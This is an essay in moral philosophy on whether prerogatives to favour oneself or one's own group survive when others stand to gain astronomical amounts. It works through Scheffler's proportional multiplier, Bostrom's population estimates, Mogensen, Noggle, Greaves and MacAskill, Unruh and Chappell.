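# Proportional moral prerogatives when the impartial stakes become astronomical

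## Prerogatives, impartial value and the size of the stakes

A moral prerogative is a permission to do less good than one could, because doing the most good would be too great a loss to oneself or to those one may favour. Parents rely on this permission when they pay for a child's music lessons with money that could have bought medicine for strangers. Philosophers have mostly studied prerogatives at about that scale, where one person's interests conflict with those of a few strangers.

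In a larger case, a community holds a store of energy that its members need to live well. If they hand it over, they will live much worse, but a far greater number of others will live well. They should hand it over if we judge by impartial value, which is the goodness of an outcome when everyone's welfare counts equally, whoever is judging. This leaves open whether they are morally required to do so, and whether the answer changes when the number of others becomes astronomical.

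### The objection that morality asks too much

Consequentialist theories hold that the right act is always the one with the best outcome, impartially considered. Critics call this too demanding. Thomas Hurka gives the usual examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*: you must give up your life if that will save just two other people, and it is wrong to spend an evening watching television if you could do more good at the food bank. Shelly Kagan (1984) writes in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* that the theory sets no limit to the sacrifice it can require, provided that the agent's own welfare is counted along with everyone else's.

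Some consequentialists reply that people usually do the most good by looking after themselves, since they know their own needs best. That may be true in ordinary life, but it doesn't help the community, whose members know that handing over the store would do more good. The argument also shows only that favouring oneself sometimes does the most good, whereas a prerogative is a permission to favour oneself when it doesn't.

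Kagan also argues that a defence of such a permission must do three things. It must explain why people may sometimes refuse to do what is best. It must preserve some requirements to help others, or it collapses into egoism. And it must explain why people may still make a sacrifice they were permitted to refuse.

The best-known attempt is Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), which starts from a complaint by Bernard Williams. Williams held that utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total satisfaction, attacks a person's integrity because it treats the projects around which he has built his life as dispensable. Scheffler thought that this complaint, read literally, would apply to almost every moral theory, since nearly all of them make a person's projects dispensable if things get bad enough. In his view, consequentialism is distinctive because it requires strict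 proportionality. It lets people give their projects only as much energy as the impartial value of doing so warrants, although they care about those projects independently of that value.

Scheffler's remedy is to let each agent give their own interests proportionately more weight than the interests of others. How much an agent must do then depends on the good at stake and the size of the sacrifice. Because the extra weight is proportional, a large enough good can still override the agent's permission to refuse the sacrifice. He wanted this result because he was looking for a view between consequentialism and egoism.

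### The test

Three letters are enough to state the idea. Let C, the cost, be the welfare that the favoured party would lose by taking the impartially better option. Let G, the impartial stake, be the welfare that others would gain if the favoured party accepted that cost. The multiplier k is the number of units of others' welfare that one unit of the favoured party's welfare may outweigh. Favouring is permissible when

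G ≤ kC.

Suppose that the community has 1,000 members and that each would lose 10 units of welfare by giving up the store, so that C is 10,000. If k is 10, the community may keep the store as long as others would gain no more than 100,000 units in total. If 2,000 others would gain 40 units each, G is 80,000 and the community may keep the store. With 3,000 others, G is 120,000 and the community must give it up. With a million others, G is 40 million, and the community may keep the store only if k is at least 4,000.

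Scheffler's own formula differs slightly because he compares the agent's sacrifice with how much worse the chosen outcome is overall, which already takes the agent's loss into account. If total welfare measures how good an outcome is, that shortfall is G − C, so a proportion of 10 in his sense lets agents favour themselves as long as G is no more than 11C. In the example, the limit rises from 100,000 to 110,000. The difference hardly matters when G is millions of times C, and comparing G directly with C is simpler.

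A more important detail of his formula is that an option has to pass against every better option available, not just the best one. Suppose that if the members handed over the whole store, they would lose 10,000 units and others would gain 90,000. Keeping everything passes that comparison, because the gain to others is less than ten times the members' loss. But the members could also hand over only the fifth of the store they would miss least, losing 1,000 units while others gain 30,000. Keeping everything fails against this option, since 30,000 is more than ten times 1,000. Once they have given the fifth they may stop, because giving the rest would mean losing another 9,000 units for a further gain to others of only 60,000. A prerogative that protects a group from losing everything may therefore still require it to give up whatever it can spare with little loss.

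The value of k is a separate problem. Hurka illustrates Scheffler's view with a weight of ten, but Scheffler gives no figure in the passage that sets out the proposal. In a note, Scheffler leaves open how great the extra weight is and whether some sacrifices are so severe that morality can never require them, however much others stand to gain. Hurka notes that a multiplier of two would still leave morality very demanding, while a multiplier of 100 would make it much less so. People who find the idea reasonable have numbers of that order in mind.

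### A permission rather than a reason

Hurka's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes two ways the extra weight can work. The agent's own good may supply a *requiring* reason, which tends to make an act obligatory, or a *permissive* factor, which tends only to make an act allowable.

On the requiring version, if the community's reason to look after itself is exactly ten times as strong, unit for unit, as its reason to help others, it has a choice only when G is exactly 10C. It must give up the store if G is larger, and it would be wrong to do so if G is smaller, because its reason to look after itself is then stronger. A community would therefore act wrongly if it accepted a loss of 10,000 units so that others could gain 80,000, which few people will believe. Kagan found the same problem in Thomas Nagel's defence of personal projects. If an agent's reasons to pursue his own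 projects outweigh his reasons to promote the general good, it is a mystery how he could be free to make the sacrifice.

One defense of requiring reasons is Derek Parfit's view that reasons of these two kinds have no precise relative strength, so within some range neither outweighs the other and the agent may act on either. Hurka doubts that ordinary permissions depend on anything so abstruse, since they would seem to survive even if the truth about reasons turned out to be perfectly precise. Other writers weigh the reasons in two stages, counting either the moral or the self-interested reason again to decide what is morally permissible. Their views give better verdicts, though Hurka thinks the double counting can look ad hoc.

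A permissive factor avoids the difficulty more simply. A permission strong enough to outweigh a duty to produce ten units for others also outweighs a duty to produce nine, or two, so the range of choice is wide even if ten is a sharp cut-off. A permission can cancel the requirement to hand over the store, but it does not make the handover wrong, and the duty to promote the good is still a reason for handing it over. So the best act is always permissible unless something else forbids it, such as a prohibition on killing. The test above should be read as allowing the community to do either when G is at most kC and requiring it to give way when G is greater.

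The permissive account has its own drawback. Many philosophers think that people have a distinctively personal reason to seek their own good, so that someone who neglects it is imprudent even if he does nothing immoral. A purely permissive factor supplies no such reason. The omission is tolerable here, since the question is whether a group *may* favour itself.

A prerogative of this kind also doesn't restrict how the favoured party gets its advantage. If a person may let two strangers die to save himself, and there is no moral difference between killing and letting die, then he may also kill two strangers to save himself. Kagan and others pressed this objection, and Scheffler later modified his prerogative to meet it. The problem doesn't arise in the community's case as described, because its members already hold the store and are only declining to part with it. A group that seized the store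 from others would need a much stronger defence.

### Where astronomical figures come from

The claim that G could be enormous rests on estimates of how many people could live in the future. The most modest estimate includes only lives on Earth. If the planet remains habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, that makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each.

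Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), gives this figure and then two larger ones. For the first of the larger figures, he supposes that biological humans settle space. He estimates how many stars could ever be reached in a universe whose expansion is accelerating, and assumes that one planet per thousand stars can house a billion people for a billion years, which gives 10³⁴ life-years. He concedes that several inputs are debatable, but an error of a few orders of magnitude would leave the total astronomical.

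The other estimate is for a future in which most minds are digital, meaning that they run on computers. It bears on ethics only if such minds have welfare that counts morally. Bostrom assumes that advanced computers could draw enough power from one star to perform 10⁴² operations per second, that emulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, and that stars last 5 billion years on average, with no new ones forming. He arrives at 10⁵⁴ years of subjective experience.

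| Scenario | Life-years | Lives of about a century |
|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| Biological humans across reachable space | 10³⁴ | 10³² |
| Minds run on computers | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵² |

The figure in the last row is consistent with its inputs. One star would support 10²⁵ minds at a time, or 5 × 10³⁴ life-years over its lifetime, and the space-settlement estimate implies roughly 10¹⁹ stars. Multiplying gives 5 × 10⁵³ life-years, which is close enough to 10⁵⁴. Bostrom also expresses the total as 10⁷¹ computational operations, but that number is too small. At 10¹⁷ operations per second, it would support 10⁵⁴ *seconds* of experience, whereas 10⁵⁴ years would take about 3 × 10⁷⁸ operations.

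A larger slip affects the sentence that people quote most. Bostrom gives the figure of 10⁵² lives only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and asks what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. (An existential risk is one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to ruin its prospects for good.) His answer is a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs give something else:

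10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom's published figure is too low by a factor of ten billion. Contributors to an online forum thread, *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, found the same discrepancy. His claim for the Earth-only estimate is correct, because a millionth of a percentage point of 10¹⁶ lives is 10⁸ lives, or a hundred times a million. Andreas Mogensen's *Moral demands and the far future* repeats the uncorrected figure while arguing that stakes of this size outweigh any multiplier a reasonable person could accept, and the correction strengthens that argument.

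G is the difference in value between two options, so it depends on how much of the future a choice affects, and none of these totals is itself a value of G. If humanity kept some resource and this displaced one ten-thousandth of the 10⁵² lives, G would be 10⁴⁸ lives. If the choice only changed the probability that those lives come about, G would be the total multiplied by that change. Using the totals to measure value also assumes, as Bostrom says explicitly, that a life has the same value whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists, and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. On ethical views that deny this, the stakes may be smaller or bounded.

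### Humanity as the favoured party

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include the 10⁵² computer-run minds. But in a choice between human beings and digital minds, the human population is the favoured party and the digital minds are the others. C is then the total that humans would lose, and the digital minds' welfare falls under G.

A population may not be able to hold a prerogative at all. Scheffler defended the prerogative for individual agents, on the grounds that each has a personal point of view from which their own projects matter more to them than their impartial value would warrant. Humanity may have no such point of view. One could try to derive the group's permission from its members' permissions. If each person may decline to give up their own share because the good it would do is at most k times what they would lose, then adding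 up the shares gives G ≤ kC for the whole group. But this addition works only when each share does good separately, so it fails when nothing is gained unless everyone gives up their share.

Hurka also reports a defence based on ownership, on which our bodies, time and resources would hardly be ours if we had to give them up whenever others would benefit slightly more. Groups own things too, so the defence extends to them fairly easily, though it is weaker when applied to galaxies that nobody has reached.

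This section nonetheless assumes that humanity as a group can hold a prerogative, with the same multiplier as an individual. Otherwise the inquiry would end here, because humanity would have to give way whenever others stood to gain more than humanity lost.

Only humanity would have this permission to favour itself. In Hurka's example, you may save yourself rather than two strangers, but a third person who can save either you or them must save the two. Similarly, an impartial third party choosing between humanity and a larger number of others would not automatically be permitted to favour humanity.

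## What a fixed multiplier permits as the stakes rise

In the community's case, the limit kC was 100,000 units of welfare. If each outsider would gain 40 units, the permission ends when there are more than 2,500 outsiders. With C unchanged, a multiplier of 100 moves that point to 25,000 outsiders, and a multiplier of a million moves it to 250 million. Any finite k leaves a finite limit, so the total gain to a large enough number of outsiders will exceed it.

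For any G, however large, there is also a finite multiplier that would protect the community: any number at or above G divided by C. But that helps only if we may choose the multiplier after we learn what is at stake. The multiplier k expresses how much more an agent may care about her own interests than about other people's, which shouldn't depend on how many people need her help. Someone who raised k whenever a larger G came along would never have to give way, and would in effect be an egoist.

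The community loses its permission to refuse this one sacrifice, but it may still favour itself in choices where others have less to gain. The result assumes that the cost, C, stays the same while G grows. If C grew as well, only the ratio of G to C would matter.

Many defenders of prerogatives want to limit how far people may favour their own interests. Seth Lazar (2019), in *Accommodating Options*, denies that anyone may do so infinitely. He imagines that a runaway trolley will kill several strangers unless he diverts it towards his son. He thinks diverting it would be wrong if there were five strangers. With 50 or 100, diverting it might be the better act, but morality couldn't require it of him. With enough strangers, morality could require it. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, makes a similar point by varying the cost instead of the numbers. Perhaps a man may save his own arm rather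 than a stranger's life, but he ought to save the stranger rather than his umbrella.

Pairs of verdicts like Parfit's put bounds on k. Suppose that losing a life is ten times as bad as losing an arm and ten million times as bad as losing an umbrella. Then k must be at least 10 for the man to be permitted to keep his arm, and below ten million for him to be required to give up his umbrella. This range is wide, though other everyday cases narrow it. Astronomical stakes are a problem because they require values of k far outside it.

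### A life against a small change in the risk of extinction

Mogensen builds the multiplier into a formula for ranking outcomes. If u is the agent's own welfare and S is the total welfare of everyone else, she may rank outcomes by

V = u + S/k,

where k is greater than 1. Making the sacrifice lowers u by C and raises S by G, so it changes V by G/k − C. That change is positive exactly when G is greater than kC, which is the test we already have. The formula does make one thing easier to see. A multiplier of a hundred million on one's own welfare is the same thing as counting everyone else's welfare at a hundred-millionth of its value.

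As Mogensen states the rule, morality requires an act only if it ranks highest on V, so the agent may refuse any act that does not. To conclude that she *must* make the sacrifice, we also need a sufficient condition, that an act is required if it alone ranks highest. Scheffler accepts a condition of this kind, since he holds that an agent must promote the best outcome when the prerogative covers none of the alternatives.

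Mogensen then applies the formula to a choice between your own life and a very small reduction in the risk of human extinction from, say, nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. On the Earth-only estimate, reducing the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Suppose your death would reduce the risk by slightly more than that. C is then one life and G is just over 100 million lives, so you may refuse only if k is more than 100 million.

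The problem is far worse on the larger estimates. If your death would lower the risk by only 10⁻²⁰, the expected gain is still 10²⁰ lives on Bostrom's published figure, so Mogensen concludes that you may refuse only if k is above 10²⁰. On the corrected figure, k would have to be above 10³⁰.

Both results depend on the estimates behind them. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad argues that writers on existential risk have inflated the value of reducing it. If the estimate of the expected gain in the Earth-only case were a million times too high, the multiplier needed there would fall to 100, which many people would accept. The same correction in the larger case would still leave the multiplier at 10¹⁴.

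### What a very large multiplier would excuse

A defender could set the multiplier k at 10²⁰. Mogensen anticipates the reply that we can tell whether a value of k is unreasonable only by looking at its implications in particular cases. If every smaller value would oblige people to die for minute reductions in the risk of extinction, that may be evidence that the large value is reasonable.

As a method this seems right. But the same k applies in every other case too, and Mogensen finds one in which a very large k does badly. Suppose that an agent can save n people for certain by accepting a probability p of her own death. Her expected cost is p lives, so she may refuse when n is at most kp, which is to say when p is at least n/k. If k is 10, she may refuse a one-in-ten risk of death to save one stranger, but she must accept a one-in-twenty risk. If k is 10²⁰ and she could save eight billion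 people, the risk she may refuse is

8 × 10⁹ / 10²⁰ = 8 × 10⁻¹¹,

or 8 in 100 billion. Mogensen compares this with an ordinary drive to the supermarket, which is much more dangerous. Even if only one such drive in a billion killed the driver, it would be more than twelve times as dangerous as the risk she could refuse while eight billion people died.

| Multiplier | Risk of death she may refuse when it would save one stranger | Risk she may refuse when it would save eight billion people |
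|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | None; she must accept certain death |
| 10⁴ | 1 in 10,000 | None; she must accept certain death |
| 10⁸ | 1 in 100 million | None; she must accept certain death |
| 10²⁰ | 1 in 10²⁰ | 8 in 10¹¹ |
| 10³⁰ | 1 in 10³⁰ | 8 in 10²¹ |

The middle column matters because it doesn't depend on the most speculative population estimates. Mogensen's Earth-only case requires a multiplier k of just over a hundred million, which would permit someone to let a stranger die to avoid a one-in-a-hundred-million risk of dying herself. If we think she should accept a one-in-a-million risk to save him, k has to be below a million, which is too low to excuse her from dying in the extinction cases.

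So a defender who judges k by its verdicts has to give up one of them, and the permission to let the stranger die seems worse to keep. His death is certain, and preventing it would take only a tiny risk. People run greater risks for a bag of groceries, which suggests that they consider this risk less bad for them than going without the groceries. A multiplier large enough to excuse refusing the risk would therefore also excuse letting eight billion people die to avoid going without the groceries.

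The calculation assumes, as Mogensen states in a note, that where only the agent's own fate is uncertain, her prospects are valued at their expected welfare. A one-in-a-thousand chance of death therefore counts as a thousandth as bad for her as certain death. He describes this as the assumption that morality doesn't require her to be risk-seeking with her own welfare. The assumption is modest, because if she could also be cautious about her own life and count a small chance of death as worse than the expected loss of welfare, she could refuse even smaller risks, and the verdicts would be even harsher.

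To escape them, a defender would need the opposite view, that morality can require people to treat a small chance of death as less bad than its probability implies. If risks below one in a million didn't count at all, for example, morality could require someone to run such a risk over and over, and after a million rounds she would have about a 63 per cent chance of being dead. A defender might instead use a lower multiplier when the expected cost is small, but then k would no longer be fixed.

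A better objection concerns the extinction case itself, where the agent's death is certain and others get only a minute change in a probability. Someone who feels sure that she needn't die to reduce the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ may be reacting to the probability, either because it seems too small to guide action or because she doubts that anyone could know it. We can check by asking whether she should die to save 10²⁰ people for certain. Nearly everyone who thinks that prerogatives have limits would say yes. If she agrees, her reluctance in the extinction case has little to do with the weight of her own life, and it was a mistake to raise k to accommodate it. She could keep a modest multiplier and object to how Mogensen calculates G.

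That objection weakens his example but not the general case against a fixed multiplier, because large stakes don't always come with small probabilities. When a community decides whether to hand over a store of energy, for example, others may be certain to gain, and the only question is how many of them there are.

### A comparison with discounting the future

Mogensen points out that economists have run into a similar difficulty. In a simple growth model he takes from Partha Dasgupta, the share of its output that a generation ought to save is roughly (r − δ)/(ηr). Here r is the return on capital, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly rate at which future welfare loses weight. With r at 4 per cent, η at 1, and δ at 0.1 per cent to allow for the chance of extinction, the share is about 97.5 per cent, and hardly anyone thinks that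 people must save that much.

One standard response is to give future welfare less weight merely because it is in the future. If we add 3 per cent a year to δ, the formula gives a saving rate of 22.5 per cent, which sounds far more reasonable. But welfare 500 years from now then counts for less than a two-millionth of the same welfare today. Mogensen points out that even at a rate of 1 per cent, cutting one living person's risk of death by one in a million would be worth about as much as preventing the deaths of 4 × 10¹⁵ people 5,000 years from now.

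Whether we discount for time or use a fixed multiplier, protecting ourselves from the demands of a vast future means giving some people almost no weight. The multiplier is cruder in one respect. Discounting for time gradually reduces the weight of distant generations and leaves strangers alive today at full weight, but a multiplier of 10²⁰ shrinks everyone else's interests relative to the agent's, including those of a person bleeding to death in front of her.

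### The same problem with ordinary stakes

Mogensen presents his argument as a sharper form of a worry that others had raised about much smaller stakes. He cites Liam Murphy, Richard Arneson and Robert Noggle, who doubted that any multiplier could keep morality's demands reasonable without giving extreme weight to the agent's interests. Helen Frowe has also raised the concern that no single weight gives acceptable answers in every case.

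Noggle (2009) gives the clearest worked example in *Give Till It Hurts?*. He imagines that he has always dreamed of learning the guitar, that fulfilling the dream matters a quarter as much to him as his eyesight, and that the lessons will cost $5,000. Early treatment for trachoma, an infection that blinds people if untreated, costs less than $2 a patient, so the same money could save the sight of 2,500 people. Measured in units of one person's eyesight, C is 0.25 and G is 2,500, so he may buy the lessons only if k is at least 10,000.

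Noggle then applies the same multiplier to an everyday case. A small fire is about to ruin a stranger's uninsured $10,000 car, and Noggle could put it out with a one-dollar bottle of water. If a dollar matters about equally to both of them, the stranger stands to lose 10,000 times as much as the water costs, so a multiplier of 10,000 lets Noggle keep his dollar. He takes this to show that Scheffler's proposal avoids relentless demands only by making the duty to help implausibly weak.

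Someone might answer that Noggle should give up the guitar, since 2,500 people would otherwise go blind. That answer would allow a lower multiplier, but it would also require him to give up much more than the guitar. At k = 1,000, he could keep the $5,000 only if losing what it buys were at least two and a half times as bad for him as going blind. At k = 100 it would have to be 25 times as bad, and at k = 10, 250 times. So if Noggle's prices are right, the multipliers that people tend to find reasonable already protect very little that money can buy. The permission disappears as soon as help is cheap enough and enough people need it, which can happen without a galactic future.

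As Hurka notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if each act in a series does others ten times as much good as the agent loses, then so does the whole series. A fixed multiplier that requires each small sacrifice therefore also requires all of them together, even if the total ruins the agent. Noggle credits James Fishkin with the general dilemma: a principle strong enough to require saving a life at a small sacrifice becomes overwhelming once there are millions of lives to save in turn, but one weak enough to avoid this permits the agent to let someone die rather than make a small sacrifice.

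In *Help!*, Frowe rejects the idea that prerogatives to care more about our own interests explain the limits of the duty to rescue. She bases those limits on how far anyone has a duty to use themselves as a means to other people's benefit. Her view doesn't give the rescuer's interests extra weight, so there is no multiplier k to set. Anyone who adopts this kind of view still has to decide whether astronomically large benefits to others could extend the duty.

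Noggle himself would treat helping others as what Kant called an imperfect duty. A person has to make other people's welfare one of her life's fundamental concerns, but she may sometimes pass up a good opportunity to promote it, just as someone devoted to restoring an old house needn't spend every free weekend on it. This fits the everyday cases well, since someone who buys the lessons can still care seriously about strangers, while someone who lets the car burn to save a dollar probably doesn't. The view is harder to apply to a population that faces one enormous choice, because latitude to skip some opportunities makes most sense when there will be others.

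Mogensen's cases raise this older worry at a much larger scale. In Noggle's example, the multiplier needed to permit keeping the guitar is the same size as the one that permits letting the car burn, and a defender might reconcile the verdicts by slightly revising one of them or by questioning the prices. The extinction cases require a multiplier between ten thousand and 10²⁶ times as large as Noggle's, so a small revision will not reconcile the verdicts.

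### The multiplier humanity would need

A whole population has more to lose than one person, so it can resist a larger stake with the same multiplier. Suppose that all eight billion people now alive would have to give up their lives, or something worth as much to them, so that a larger number of others could live. C is then 8 × 10⁹ lives. If 10¹⁶ others would live, humanity may refuse only if k is at least

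10¹⁶ / (8 × 10⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁶,

or 1.25 million. A single person facing the same 10¹⁶ lives would need a multiplier eight billion times as large.

| Others who would live | Multiplier humanity would need |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁶ |
| 10³² | 1.25 × 10²² |
| 10⁵² | 1.25 × 10⁴² |

These figures are for a case in which the present population must give up everything it has to secure an entire future, and both the loss and the gain are certain. If only one ten-thousandth of the 10⁵² lives depended on the choice, the multiplier in the last row would drop to about 10³⁸, which is no easier to defend. If humanity's own descendants also stood to lose, C would be larger and the multiplier smaller. If instead each person had to give up only one per cent of the value of a life, C would fall to 8 × 10⁷ lives and every multiplier in the table would rise a hundredfold. Refusing a small loss is therefore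 harder to justify than refusing a total one.

Any multiplier that someone might actually propose would protect humanity only when the stakes are well below the Earth-only total. With k at 10, humanity could refuse to give up its existence as long as no more than 80 billion others would live in its place. With k at 100, the limit is 800 billion. Even Noggle's 10,000, which he thinks far too generous, gives a limit of 80 trillion, or 0.8 per cent of the Earth-only total, so humanity would have to give up its existence if one per cent of that total were at stake.

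Only the multiplier of 1.25 million looks like one a defender might try to accept. It is 125 times as large as Noggle's, and it would permit someone to let $1.25 million of a stranger's property burn to save a dollar of their own. A defender could avoid this by giving humanity a higher multiplier than any of its members has, on the ground that the loss of a whole people is worse than the sum of the individual losses. But the small-risk test also applies to groups. Suppose that humanity could save another world of eight billion people by accepting a one in 1.25 million risk of its own extinction. Its expected loss would be 6,400 lives. A multiplier of 1.25 million would permit humanity to refuse and let the other world die. The multiplier in the last row of the table would permit it to refuse even if the risk were one in 1.25 × 10⁴².

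## Whether very large stakes must override minor permissions

A permission based on a fixed multiplier is overridden when the stakes are large enough, because it depends on comparing what the favoured party would lose with what others would gain. Someone who wants the permission to hold at any scale could deny that it depends on this comparison. Perhaps a person may spend the evening at home however much good she could do elsewhere, so the size of G would not matter.

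In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that minor permissions, at least, can't work like this. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. Most of the paper is about which options are best, but they also want to show what people ought to do. Since they don't assume consequentialism, they have to address prerogatives.

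### The stakes-sensitivity argument

The argument has two premises:

1. An agent ought to choose a near-best option if the stakes for impartial value are very high, no serious side-constraint applies, and her prerogatives are comparatively minor.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet all three conditions.

It follows that people ought to choose a near-best option in those decisions. A side-constraint is a prohibition, such as the one on torture, that can apply even when breaking it would do more good. A near-best option achieves a large share of the available benefit, such as 90 per cent in one illustration. What people ought to do depends on the probabilities they should assign, so the argument applies to expected gains as well as certain ones.

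Richard Yetter Chappell's *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls the first premise the Stakes-Sensitivity Principle and describes it as extremely modest. The principle doesn't go as far as many opponents of consequentialism, who think that even serious constraints give way when enough is at stake. Greaves and MacAskill allow that a parent may always be permitted to save her child's life, however much good she could do otherwise. So someone can accept the principle without accepting any finite multiplier for losses of that kind. They have to accept only that when the loss is minor, they may no longer refuse once G is large enough.

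The second premise is most plausible when someone has already decided to give money away. Suppose a donor has $10,000 to give. Greaves and MacAskill use a figure of about $4,000 per life saved by malaria bednets, so her money would save 2.5 people on average. They also suppose, for illustration, that $10 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 and that smaller sums have proportionate effects. Her gift would then lower it by one in 100 billion. (They print one in ten billion, which is ten times too high.) In the smallest future they tabulate, with 10¹⁴ lives to come, that reduction is worth 1,000 lives in expectation. The donor gives up $10,000 either way, so she can hardly object that the better option costs her too much.

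Choosing a career for the sake of the far future may involve some sacrifice, but they think it is not close to the kind that an absolute prerogative might let people refuse. They find it less clear how much people should give in total, or how much a society should spend on the future at the expense of its present members, but they say rich societies are nowhere near any plausible cap on required sacrifice.

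### Evidence from emergencies and public decisions

In support of the principle, Greaves and MacAskill cite a common objection to Kant's view that one shouldn't lie even to save a friend's life, namely that he ignored how much was at stake. That example concerns a constraint, but Greaves and MacAskill find a similar pattern with prerogatives in wartime. People may normally buy luxuries, live with their families and avoid significant risks to their lives, but a war can plausibly override all of these permissions.

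Risking one's life is not a minor matter, so the wartime examples, if they work, support something stronger than the principle. But war changes more than the stakes. The people who fight usually belong to the community in danger, they benefit when others do their share, and their government has some authority to call on them. A cleaner test is whether people should give up luxuries for a population with which they have no such ties. If enough lives depended on it, most of us would probably say yes, which is all the principle requires. Far fewer would say that a nation must accept its own destruction so that a larger nation can live, and the wartime examples do not support that claim.

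Greaves and MacAskill also cite Thomas Nagel's observation that public morality tends to be more consequentialist than private morality. They suggest that this is partly because governments usually decide matters with higher stakes, although Nagel emphasised a different explanation. Another possible reason is that officials act on behalf of other people and so have fewer interests of their own to favour. If high stakes are the reason, a decision about the resources of many galaxies should be about as consequentialist as a decision can be. If the reason is instead the official's role, officials acting for humanity must be impartial among human beings, but they may not have to give outsiders the same weight.

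Some philosophers would reject assumptions on which the principle depends. Judith Jarvis Thomson denied that there is any such thing as the good that we could maximise. Greaves and MacAskill reply that anyone who holds her view must still explain why minor permissions give way when a huge amount is at stake, and that any such explanation will probably lead to similar conclusions. Others accept that outcomes can be better or worse but deny that all such differences affect what we ought to do. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen raises this objection about adding up small gains. A related objection concerns choices that determine who will exist.

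### Unruh's limited duty to help

Charlotte Unruh makes a more direct attack in *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. She objects to the account of morality that she thinks underlies the principle. On that account, everyone has a general duty to do as much good as possible, and prerogatives exempt people from the parts that demand too much sacrifice. When the sacrifice is small and the stakes are high, the exemption lapses and the whole duty applies.

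Unruh denies that there is any such general duty. She thinks beneficence, the duty to help others, is limited from the start. Chappell quotes her as saying that people should help others "often enough", but needn't choose what is best for others even when doing so would not be much of a sacrifice. On this view, a prerogative is latitude in how one helps. The donor with $10,000 may give it to a malaria charity because she cares about malaria, without having to show that giving it to reduce the risk of extinction would be a sacrifice.

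The difference from a multiplier is clearest when C is zero. Under the test G ≤ kC, kC is then zero too, so the agent must help however large k is. On Unruh's view, the agent may decline, provided that she does enough on other occasions. This permission also doesn't shrink as G grows. Unruh says that the strength of our reasons to help plausibly depends on our commitments, intentions and relationships, "in addition to or instead of" the number of interests at stake. But she means justifying reasons, which make helping reasonable without making it obligatory, so even if a larger number strengthens them, it doesn't turn them into a duty.

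This view is compatible with caring about the future. Unruh argues in *On our special relationship with future generations* that we have special responsibilities to future people because we bring them into existence, which distinguishes them from strangers in a faraway galaxy. If the same reasoning applied to digital minds that humans create, humanity could owe them a great deal. But that obligation would come from having created them, and it isn't obvious that humanity would also have to create more, or make room for minds that someone else had created.

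### Chappell's costless rescues

Chappell imagines a person drowning in a pond while an agent's finger rests on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. The agent lifts her finger without pressing the button, and explains that a rescue wouldn't advance the cause of music, to which she is committed. Her refusal is plainly not decent, and Chappell concludes that everyone's interests give us at least some reason to help them, whatever causes we have adopted.

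Chappell then adds another button that would support the arts, and stipulates that only the first button pressed has any effect. Some people may now think the agent is allowed to support the arts and let the person drown. But suppose the rescue button would instead avert a genocide. He thinks it would clearly be indecent not to press it, so even if there is a permission to favour one's own causes, it depends on the stakes.

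The pond case is a serious problem for Unruh. If the duty to help requires only that we help often enough, someone who has already done her share may lift her finger and let the person drown. Chappell acknowledges that Unruh's phrase is "not particularly costly", whereas his case involves no sacrifice at all, but the idea of latitude doesn't explain why we may refuse the first kind of help and not the second.

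Unruh's best response may be to add a strict duty of easy rescue, separate from the limited duty of beneficence. That would cover the case of the drowning person. It would also forbid the agent to support the arts while a genocide went ahead. But if she may support the arts when only one person is drowning, the duty of rescue must get stronger as the number in danger grows. Stakes would then matter again, at least for people who already exist and face disaster. For digital minds, much would depend on whether they were already running. Giving humanity's energy to running minds that would otherwise shut down looks like a rescue, but giving up humanity's claim to a galaxy so that new minds could exist would still fall under the limited duty to help.

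The two also disagree about what it means for beneficence to be personal. Unruh borrows from David Wiggins the idea that beneficence is limited "by its true nature". Chappell replies that Wiggins used the phrase for a different claim, that beneficence gives us no reason at all to commit atrocities for the greater good. Chappell adds that the principle already sets aside cases with serious side-constraints. Wiggins also held that a beneficent person helps particular people and causes, and does not aim to increase the total good. Chappell agrees, but points out that someone who cares equally about each individual and weighs their competing interests sensibly will still prefer the outcome with the most welfare. A defender of limited beneficence therefore needs a further reason why we may care about some people and ignore others.

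### Duty and what there is most reason to do

Unruh's opponents could concede that nobody has a duty to do what is best for the far future and claim only that doing so would be better. Unruh replies that if sacrifices for present and future people both go beyond duty, it is unclear what difference the future stakes make. Saving resources for the future would be just one of many ways to fulfil an imperfect duty.

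Chappell thinks this gives duty too much importance. A good person deciding what to do wants to know more than the least she can get away with. When the stakes are high, she will want to choose well, weighing everything that matters, including anything unrelated to impartial value. He thinks that if "ought" refers to this sort of choice, the principle is indisputable. He also doubts that moral philosophers all mean the same thing when they call an act required.

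Even if Chappell is right that good people think this way, humanity may still be permitted to favour itself. If the principle is true only of what there is most reason to do, a population could ignore enormous stakes and still act permissibly, though it would be choosing badly. A purely permissive prerogative allows this. To show that humanity *must* give way, he needs his claim that the agent at the pond acts indecently, because that claim is about what she is permitted to do.

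### Riedener on distant people

In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Stefan Riedener objects to a different part of the longtermist argument. He denies that we should care as much about people in the far future as we do about strangers alive today.

One reason Riedener gives is that we can't genuinely appreciate what will make far-future people's lives good. He assumes that a good life consists at least partly of particular goods, such as friendship and achievement, and that in a million years these will take forms we can't imagine. If so, we can promote far-future welfare only in the abstract. He thinks there is something inauthentic about this, as there is when a Zen teacher praises a clarity of mind she has never experienced.

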